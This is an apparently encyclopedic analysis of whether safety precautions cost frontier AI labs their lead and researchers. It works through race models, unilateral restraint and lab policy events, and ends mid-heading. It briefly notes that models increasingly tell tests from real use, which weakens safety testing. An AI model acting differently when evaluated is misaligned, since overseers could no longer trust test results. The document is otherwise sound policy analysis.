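# Safety precautions as a competitive disadvantage for AI labs: effects on the race and on recruiting researchers

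## The argument that caution costs a lab its lead and its researchers

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known include Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies take precautions to very different degrees. A precaution is any step a lab takes to lower the risk from its models, if the step uses time or computing power, makes the models less useful, or limits what the lab can publish. Researchers call these drawbacks the safety tax, or the alignment tax.

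A lab can take fewer precautions than its rivals, which is why people worry that caution puts a lab at a disadvantage. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed". For example, a lab that delays a model for more testing could lose market share to a less cautious competitor, though they don't estimate how much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the stronger claim that building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so those who ignore safety may build it first.

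### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. Precautions use time, computing power or staff that a lab could have spent on making its models more capable.
2. The lab therefore advances more slowly, or releases its models later, than it would have done.
3. A less careful rival uses the gap to win customers, money or the technical lead.
4. Researchers who feel restricted move to that rival.
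5. The most careful labs end up with the least influence over how AI develops.

Step 4 is partly independent of the steps before it. A lab could keep pace with its rivals and still lose researchers who want to publish freely, or fall behind without losing staff. Step 5 matters most to people who care about safety rather than one company's success, because if it holds, a lab that takes more care mainly gives less careful labs more influence over the future.

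*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may value safety and still believe that going slower would leave them at a disadvantage, though it adds that competition does not always reduce safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slow down. Economists have built formal models of this problem, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces those models to work on patent races in the 1970s and 1980s.

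The labs' own proposals reflect the same worry. They distinguish between one lab slowing down while its rivals remain free to choose and a common rule that binds every competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), later committed the company to one measure on its own, ongoing access for outside evaluators, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination across the industry and between governments.

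### The opposite case

The opposing argument is that precautions prevent failures that would have set the lab back more than the precautions did. Customers and governments prefer a supplier they can trust, and researchers who want to work carefully look for a lab that lets them. A careful lab can therefore keep up or lead, and its rivals copy its practices to compete.

A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should increase safety spending for many types of accident. It also argues that frontier labs neglect research into rare catastrophes. The difference seems to lie in who bears the harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that produces sexual images of people without their consent, which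 harms the victims but largely not the company. A lab may well recover what it spends on protecting its own customers, but it earns little from guarding against a remote disaster that would affect everyone. The competitive-disadvantage argument is therefore strongest for precautions against such disasters.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the opposite view, that caution helps a lab recruit, through a mechanism Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell this to the companies they turned down, as Amodei asks them to, those companies take more interest in the practice. These claims come from an employer with a reputation to keep up, and Amodei gives no counts to support them. Amodei also concedes that caution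 can set a lab back, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government provides some evidence for both sides. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This closely matches step 3 of the argument. In the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, but a few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting trust, and the dispute continued after them. Nolan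 (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that October that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

### Slower research and later release

"Slower" in step 2 can mean that a lab takes longer to build a more capable model, or that it builds the model on time but takes longer to sell it. The public can't tell these apart because it sees only releases. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Those systems also help build their successors. Anthropic told investors, in passages Nolan quotes, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. A lab that withholds a model from its customers can still use it for this work.

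Testing mostly does not slow research, because other staff can start on the next model while the finished one is tested. Staff and outside experts measure whether the finished model could, say, help with a cyberattack, and red teams (people who play the attacker) look for ways around its safeguards. These tests delay the model's release and take up people and computing power. The delay could grow, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reliable testing harder. Testing starts to affect research itself when evaluators also examine the training process, as the evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit are meant to do.

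Deployment safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or restrictions on who gets access, make a model less useful because some legitimate customers are refused. They can also shorten a delay in releasing it. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards instead of holding them back. Such safeguards are often missing inside the labs, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers quoted in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Where they are missing, the safeguards hardly hinder the lab's research, but they also do nothing about the risks of internal use.

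A lab that limits publication of its methods loses little speed and may protect its lead. The restriction hurts researchers who want public credit for their work, so it is more relevant to step 4 than to step 2. Companies already withhold details of their training data for commercial reasons, among others, so an outsider can rarely tell a safety motive from a business one.

Withholding a finished model costs a lab revenue but need not slow its research. It could even speed research up for a while, because the lab could run experiments on the computing power that would have served customers. Only a pause in training stops progress directly. Amodei uses "pacing" for a middle course in which training continues but companies take enough time to make each model safe. He also wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems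 with less and less human involvement. That limit would be a severe constraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that this process is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

So the argument is weakest for a filter on a public chatbot and strongest for a limit on how fast a lab may use AI to improve AI.

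### Why a lead and a few researchers might matter

A delay of a few months could hurt a lab that loses its lead, because the revenue and investment that one model brings in pay for the next. By Bengio and colleagues' account, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Customers seem to notice relative quality. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with others, although revenue still rose by nearly half in three months. How long a lab can delay depends on its reserves. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, enough to survive a late release, against roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, which the company could not meet without keeping its customers.

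Influence is another reason for a lab to keep its lead. Amodei argues that a leading company influences other companies' practices more than a follower can, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in December 2026 that Anthropic has sped up the race by believing that it must lead because only it would take the right precautions (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). If Zarkesh is right, a careful lab that gives up its lead loses influence but also does less to speed up the race.

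*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats key decision-makers as sincerely believing that whoever wins the race decides the fate of humanity. Anyone who believes this will see even a short delay as a serious disadvantage, whether or not the belief is true.

Labs compete for researchers with what *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls "ever-growing pay packages", because a good idea about how to train a model applies to the whole computing budget. A method that saves a tenth of a billion-dollar training run is worth $100 million, however few people thought of it. Bengio and colleagues also find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which researchers have to invent. A researcher who leaves takes along knowledge of what worked and what failed, and the failures are perhaps more useful for a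 rival to know about. This may change as models do more of the research, though it is unclear whether individuals will then matter less or whether the few who direct the models will matter even more.

Step 4 also assumes that researchers dislike limits, but many apparently accept some. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement was about slowing the whole field, so it does not show whether they would stay at a lab that slowed down alone.

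### What would count as evidence

Nobody can run the same lab with and without precautions, and labs differ in funding, chips and staff, so a careful lab's position in the race neither confirms nor refutes the argument. A careful lab in the lead, for instance, might have led by more without its precautions. It helps to measure what a lab loses by taking a particular precaution, or to follow one lab before and after a decision. A safety-focused lab is one that presents caution as part of its purpose. Anthropic, for example, commits itself in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A risk-accepting lab takes fewer precautions than its rivals in exchange for speed. Both terms are relative, and people dispute which labs they fit.

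| Step | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precautions use resources | Measured losses of time, computing power or performance from a particular precaution | Precautions that cost almost nothing, or that also improve the product |
| 2. The lab advances or releases later | A lab holds back for safety reasons, and its later models also arrive late | One release slips, but later models arrive on schedule |
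| 3. A rival gains | Customers or investors switch during the delay and stay away | Customers wait, come back, or choose the lab for its care |
| 4. Restricted researchers leave | At similar pay, researchers move mostly toward labs with fewer limits | Safety-focused labs keep and attract staff at least as well, or people quit labs they find too careless |
| 5. Careful labs lose influence | Safety-focused labs drop from the frontier, and rivals abandon the practices they had copied | Safety-focused labs stay at the frontier, and rivals adopt their precautions |

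## Race models: how competition changes the level of safety

Race models describe mathematically how several developers, who each gain by finishing first, choose how much safety to give up for speed. They can help work out under what conditions competition weakens precautions, and whether a careful lab loses its lead or gives up precautions to keep it. They contain no data on real labs, so they can't show how large the disadvantage from caution is.

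To predict what developers will do, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to race, even though both would be better off if neither did. Some games have several equilibria, and the outcome then depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

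Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful.

Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team one for one, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

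A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity mostly measures how much worse it is to come second than first, and it needn't involve any hostility.

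The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so a small cut in safety can win the race. No team takes any precautions in the only equilibrium for that case.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

The simplest case to solve is a race between two teams, a leader and a follower, where each knows how capable the other is. D is the leader's advantage in capability.

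1. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s and wins. The follower then expects a payoff of (1 − e) × s, because the AI works with probability s and a rival's working AI is worth 1 − e.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up for the leader's advantage by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its expected payoff would also be just below s − D, since its own AI would work with that probability.
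3. Overtaking gains the follower nothing as long as s − D is no more than (1 − e) × s. This simplifies to s ≤ D/e.
4. The leader's own expected payoff is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have and still win. It chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The follower has to stay close enough that the leader can't take more care without losing. It does this with a safety level of (1 − e) × D/e, at which the two scores are equal and the leader wins the tie. (Some pairs of choices with less safety are also equilibria, but in those the follower picks a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win with it.) In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) use a more general model in which luck also affects who wins. They get the same safety levels when they reduce the role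 of luck to zero.

With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Follower's safety | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of disaster | 60% | 80% |
| Expected payoffs (leader, follower) | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |
| Payoffs if both chose complete safety | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

In the first column, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a level just under 0.3, which is better for the follower than the 0.25 it expects from losing. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it already expects 0.2 from losing, so it stays behind.

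A smaller lead reduces safety because the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions. The follower never takes more care than the leader, and people who played a race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise took more risks when they were behind.

The more capable team still wins in this model, but it gives up most of its safety to stay ahead. A lab that insisted on more care than D/e would lose, so the fear of falling behind is justified, but a lab that acts on this fear by taking less care does not fall behind. This makes the fear hard to check against the historical record, because a careful lab that stayed ahead may have done so by becoming less careful.

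The last row of the table shows that at an enmity of 0.5, both teams would do better under a common rule requiring complete safety. At an enmity of 1, the follower expects nothing with or without the rule, so it has no reason to agree to it. Bova and colleagues study a way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" under which firms pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. If firms pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own success, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety would double to 0.8.

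### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to the situation in AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n).

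In the private case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e × n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones mostly don't. In the public case everyone knows everything, and D/e applies to the top two teams however many there are. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

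| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to do so. Whether private or public information is safer depends on the parameter values. With private information the danger comes from a weak team winning, while with public information it comes from two strong teams learning that they are close. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information.

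Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result does not always hold. Public information can push close rivals into a dangerous race, but it can also show teams that they are too far apart to bother racing. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. When luck plays a large part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Real labs' capabilities are only partly public, since a rival can test the models that a lab releases but not the stronger ones it keeps inside. It is therefore unclear from the model whether a lab should hide its progress for the sake of safety.

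### Dividing scarce resources between speed and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team gives up speed for safety directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between the two. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival.

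If the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. According to UChicago Harris (2026), this happens because each firm shifts a larger share of its own budget to speed to outpace the others.

The more surprising result is that firms in markets above a critical size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from achieving it. An example with invented numbers shows how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose AGI brings a 60 percent chance of a disaster that costs every firm 10, and a 40 percent chance of a prize worth 10 to whoever built it. A firm without rivals would expect 4 − 6 = −2, so it would not build AGI. If a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −6, while a firm that joins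 with an even chance of winning expects −4. So it joins, although both firms would do better if neither built AGI.

The expected loss of 6 is the same whether or not the firm takes part, so it cancels out of the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres its model of the AGI race on the same cancellation. The loss cancels exactly only if joining doesn't make the disaster more likely. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms do increase the risk, but above the critical size, firms still race.

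Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make doom more likely in markets above that critical size, but can make it less likely in markets with fewer firms, where developers have room to spend on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few labs were racing. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

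In the model, labs also have a reason to ask for regulation that binds them, because a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to keep pace. A company can therefore want such a rule out of self-interest, so the calls for common rules from Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence of how cautious either company is.

### Whether a commitment to caution slows rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to slower, safer development. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, presumably because they need less speed to win. All the firms can end up better off.

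The Armstrong model shows how much this depends on who else is in the race. Go back to the two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and suppose that the leader binds itself to complete safety before the follower chooses. The follower now wins, but it needs to cut its safety only to just under 0.8 to do so. The probability of disaster falls from 60 percent to about 20 percent. The leader loses the race and still expects 0.4, the same as before, because it benefits from its rival's safer AI. A careful lab that gives up its lead in this way has had a large influence on the outcome. (With an enmity of 1 the risk would fall even further, but the leader would expect nothing and would hardly volunteer.)

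If a third team is only 0.05 behind the second and the leader commits to complete safety, the other two compete with each other, and the winner ends up with a safety level of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The probability of disaster rises to 90 percent, compared with 60 percent if the leader had kept racing. People at safety-focused labs fear this outcome when they argue against stepping back. The effect of one lab's caution therefore depends more on how close its rivals are to each other than on the gap between that lab and its nearest rival.

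The commitment also has to be credible. A leader that quietly cut its safety again would win the race back, so rivals that suspected it might do this would have no reason to relax.

### More competitors can mean more risk or less

In both models, more competitors generally make a race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model with public information, this happens because extra teams narrow the gap between the best two. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so going from two teams to five halves it and leaves the leader with half as much of a lead to trade for safety.

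As an exception, adding teams can lower the probability of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts from different assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion, although Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper. In this model, every player ends up with a product and chooses how tightly to restrict what its technology can do. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, which increases its owner's chance of winning the prize or share of the prize. They also increase the chance of a catastrophe, and this chance depends only on the least restricted product.

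Under that last assumption, a player that restricts its product more than its rivals do gives up part of the prize without reducing the risk, because the most reckless player sets the risk. In every equilibrium where players don't choose at random, all players therefore settle on the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. The preferences of the most reckless player determine which levels can be equilibria. If everyone else takes no precautions, the best response is to take none, so complete recklessness is always a possible equilibrium.

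Polborn then asks how safe the best equilibrium can be. Suppose that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and that making a product 1 percent stronger than a rival's improves its odds against that rival by about 35 percent. If risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If a 1 percent advantage improves the odds by only about 3 percent, the chances are 7, 4 and 3 percent. In both examples, the risk is highest with two players. With more players, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe hurts each player just as much. The result holds if even the player keenest to win would refuse a coin toss between winning and a catastrophe.

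The race models differ on whether adding one more lab makes the race worse. Polborn's is closer to today's market, in which several companies sell AI models at the same time and a slightly weaker model still earns money, while the other two are closer to a race for a single breakthrough that ends the competition.

### A single winner and a single choice

In the Armstrong model, one team wins, and even the smallest advantage is enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck decide part of the outcome and find that races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less. When luck matters more, a team that cuts safety takes on the full extra risk for only a slightly better chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two countries, also with an uncertain winner, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to halt the development of superintelligence.

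In other models, firms earn money during the race. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the income from intermediate products in every round, in proportion to their speed. This makes the contest less all-or-nothing but adds another cost to taking precautions, since a slow team earns less in each round as well as at the end. This fits frontier labs well, because they fund their next AI model partly with income from the last.

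A race to the bottom is only one possible outcome once labs can watch and respond to each other. The teams in the Armstrong model can't do this, because they choose once, at the same moment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop for good, after which each still earns profits from what it has built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop as well. If it takes long enough for each firm to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms adjust their speed continuously, finds that at intermediate levels of danger both racing and pacing are equilibria. Faster progress in safety research favours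 pacing but doesn't rule out racing.

### When safety costs less speed, or improves the product

The assumption that safety and speed compete for the same resources has an even larger effect on the results. Suppose that each unit of safety reduces speed by k units instead of one. The derivation for two teams still holds, and the leader's safety becomes D/(k × e). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Research that makes precautions slow development less can therefore raise safety as much as a longer lead can. The value of k is low for tests on a finished model and high for a pause in training.

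If safety makes the product better, k is zero or negative. A team then gains nothing by cutting safety, so every team chooses as much as it can. The main results of the Armstrong model all fail, because the size of the lead, enmity, the number of teams and what they know about each other no longer affect the risk. Polborn's results also fail, because they depend on restrictions making a product weaker. The finding that more firms shift resources from safety to speed fails too if the same spending serves both purposes. Fiercer competition might even increase safety.

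Usually only part of safety improves the product. Suppose that the first 0.3 units don't slow development, because customers want a model that doesn't delete their files, and that the rest slows it by the full amount. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can then keep a safety level of 0.5 (0.3 plus its lead), instead of only 0.2. Competition still erodes any safety above 0.5, which includes most precautions against rare catastrophes.

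Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can be rational for a firm to take part in a race that it wishes nobody were running. This result could hold even if much of safety paid for itself, as long as some risk of catastrophe remained that the firm couldn't escape by staying out.

### Researchers who change sides

The Armstrong model leaves out the movement of researchers. As Bova and colleagues describe it, a team's capability reflects its talent, money and other resources, all of which are fixed before the team decides how careful to be. The model therefore can't support the claim that caution drives researchers away or the claim that it attracts them, but a modeler could easily add either effect and see what follows.

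Suppose researchers leave the more careful team for its rival, taking 0.25 units of capability with them for each unit of difference in safety. The gap between the teams changes by twice that amount, because one team loses what the other gains. Each unit of safety now reduces a team's speed by 1.5 units, and the leader in the example (with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5) can maintain a safety level of only about 0.27 instead of 0.4. If researchers move to the more careful team at the same rate, each unit of safety reduces speed by 0.5 units and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8. At twice that rate, safety doesn't reduce speed at all, and the pressure to cut it disappears.

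In this example, attracting researchers raises the leader's safety by 0.4, while losing them at the same rate lowers it by only about 0.13.

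## Models of one lab slowing down alone

When one lab slows down or takes more care alone (unilateral restraint), its rivals could speed up to take its place, slow down too, or carry on as before. In the Armstrong model, a leader that committed to complete safety made the race safer or more dangerous depending on how close its rivals were to each other. Economists have since built models in which labs divide their computing power or change speed over time. In the most detailed of these models, the rivals slow down a little, and a lab that slows down alone achieves less than a third of what a rule for all labs would.

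### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three labs over a period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The period starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and a fixed share of its choosing to research on more capable models. It uses the rest to serve customers.

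In the model, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, which represents market leadership. Each lab also has a business of fixed value that it keeps regardless of who wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

Gan uses these numbers to describe a scenario and does not present them as estimates. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If labs move at full speed in the scenario, they put half of their computing power into research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

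Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month. Lowering it by 0.01 raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1 percent of its current level. If all the labs take a month longer, they have more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but dangerous models are also in use for longer. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by nearly 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.083, the value of a month, V.

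Whether a single lab would accept the delay depends on four other quantities. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much less a lab values income that arrives a month later. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total potential earnings. Suppose the labs are tied and one of them considers finishing a month later.

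1. Each lab's models cause 1/N of the total danger. If the hazard falls by V when every lab delays, it falls by only V/N when one does.
2. The lab waits a month longer for its earnings, which costs it a fraction r of their value.
3. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, falls by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a fraction of the lab's expected earnings, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.
4. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

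In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected earnings by 2.5 percent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Because the lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three labs would, V has to be three times this loss, or about 8.3 percent.

If a common rule makes all the labs delay together, no lab's chance of winning changes and the hazard falls by the full V. The labs as a group gain from another month of delay whenever V is above r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab gains only when V is above 8.3 percent, a threshold 33 times as high. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that threshold.

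| | Computing power for research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule here is the one that would earn the labs the most in total. Because the labs lose everything in a catastrophe, the rule is very strict even though it leaves out effects on everyone outside the industry.

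In Gan's model, a lab can cut its research substantially without falling far behind. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small because Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. Every lab's computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. If one lab halved its research and the other two changed nothing, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 27 percent.

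### How the rivals respond

When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But they also have a reason to speed up, because a head start helps most when a lab's chance of winning is near one half. A rival whose chance rises from one third toward one half therefore gains more from each extra month of lead. Gan shows that the reason to slow down is stronger if the prize is large enough.

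When one of N equal labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down too if the prize's share π of what the labs could earn is above (N − 2)/(N − 1), and speed up if it is below. With two labs, the rival always slows down. The threshold is one half with three labs and three quarters with five, so a careful lab's rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more labs. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize share of one half, which is exactly at the threshold, so the rivals don't respond to a small cut.

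The other two labs do respond to a large cut. The table shows what happens when one lab reduces its research share from 50 percent and the others adjust. The last column is calculated from Gan's formulas for finishing dates and odds.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule at that share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
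|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |

A modest part of the benefit comes from the rivals slowing down. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent in the last case, the chance of a catastrophe would have fallen to 61 percent instead of 57. Most of the remaining danger comes from the two labs that are still racing, and the careful lab can do little about it.

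A careful lab's financial loss depends heavily on how much it cuts research. By Gan's payoff formula, a lab that cuts its research share to 10 percent loses only about 2 percent of its expected earnings, because the lower risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for its smaller chance of winning the prize. If it cuts the share to 0.06 percent, it loses about a fifth of its expected earnings. Moderate restraint therefore barely reduces the lab's earnings, but it does reduce its chance of leading the market, which is what matters to people who want careful labs to have influence.

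The rivals benefit more than the lab that holds back. In the 10 percent case, each rival expects to earn about 40 percent more than before. If all three labs kept to 10 percent, each would expect to earn nearly twice as much as in the race. The labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge, though, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026 either, in which labs agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed.

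### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions. Gan chose κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the 8.3 percent isn't evidence of how strongly real labs compete. The 69 months and the effects of unilateral restraint are results, but they depend on the same assumptions.

The speed of the race is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If a head start matters half as much as assumed, the labs put only 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent. With two labs instead of three, the research share falls to 11 percent, and with four it rises to 95 percent. The best research share under a common rule changes much less, staying below 0.2 percent when Gan varies the length of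 the full-speed period from 9 to 36 months.

The results also depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the reduction required under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize. In surveys of AI researchers, typical estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though these cover more than a race at full speed.

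Better safety research makes the labs race faster. If they learned a quarter more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise their research share to 61 percent, which would bring the chance to 66 percent. A careful lab that shares its safety research could therefore make the race both safer and faster.

Gan's model leaves out income from customers during the race. A lab that cuts research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power has nearly twice as much left for customers, but earns nothing extra. In reality that income could offset part of the loss from slowing down, unless customers left for a rival with a better AI model. The labs also choose their research share once and can't change it when they see what the others do.

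### Slowing down first and waiting for the rival

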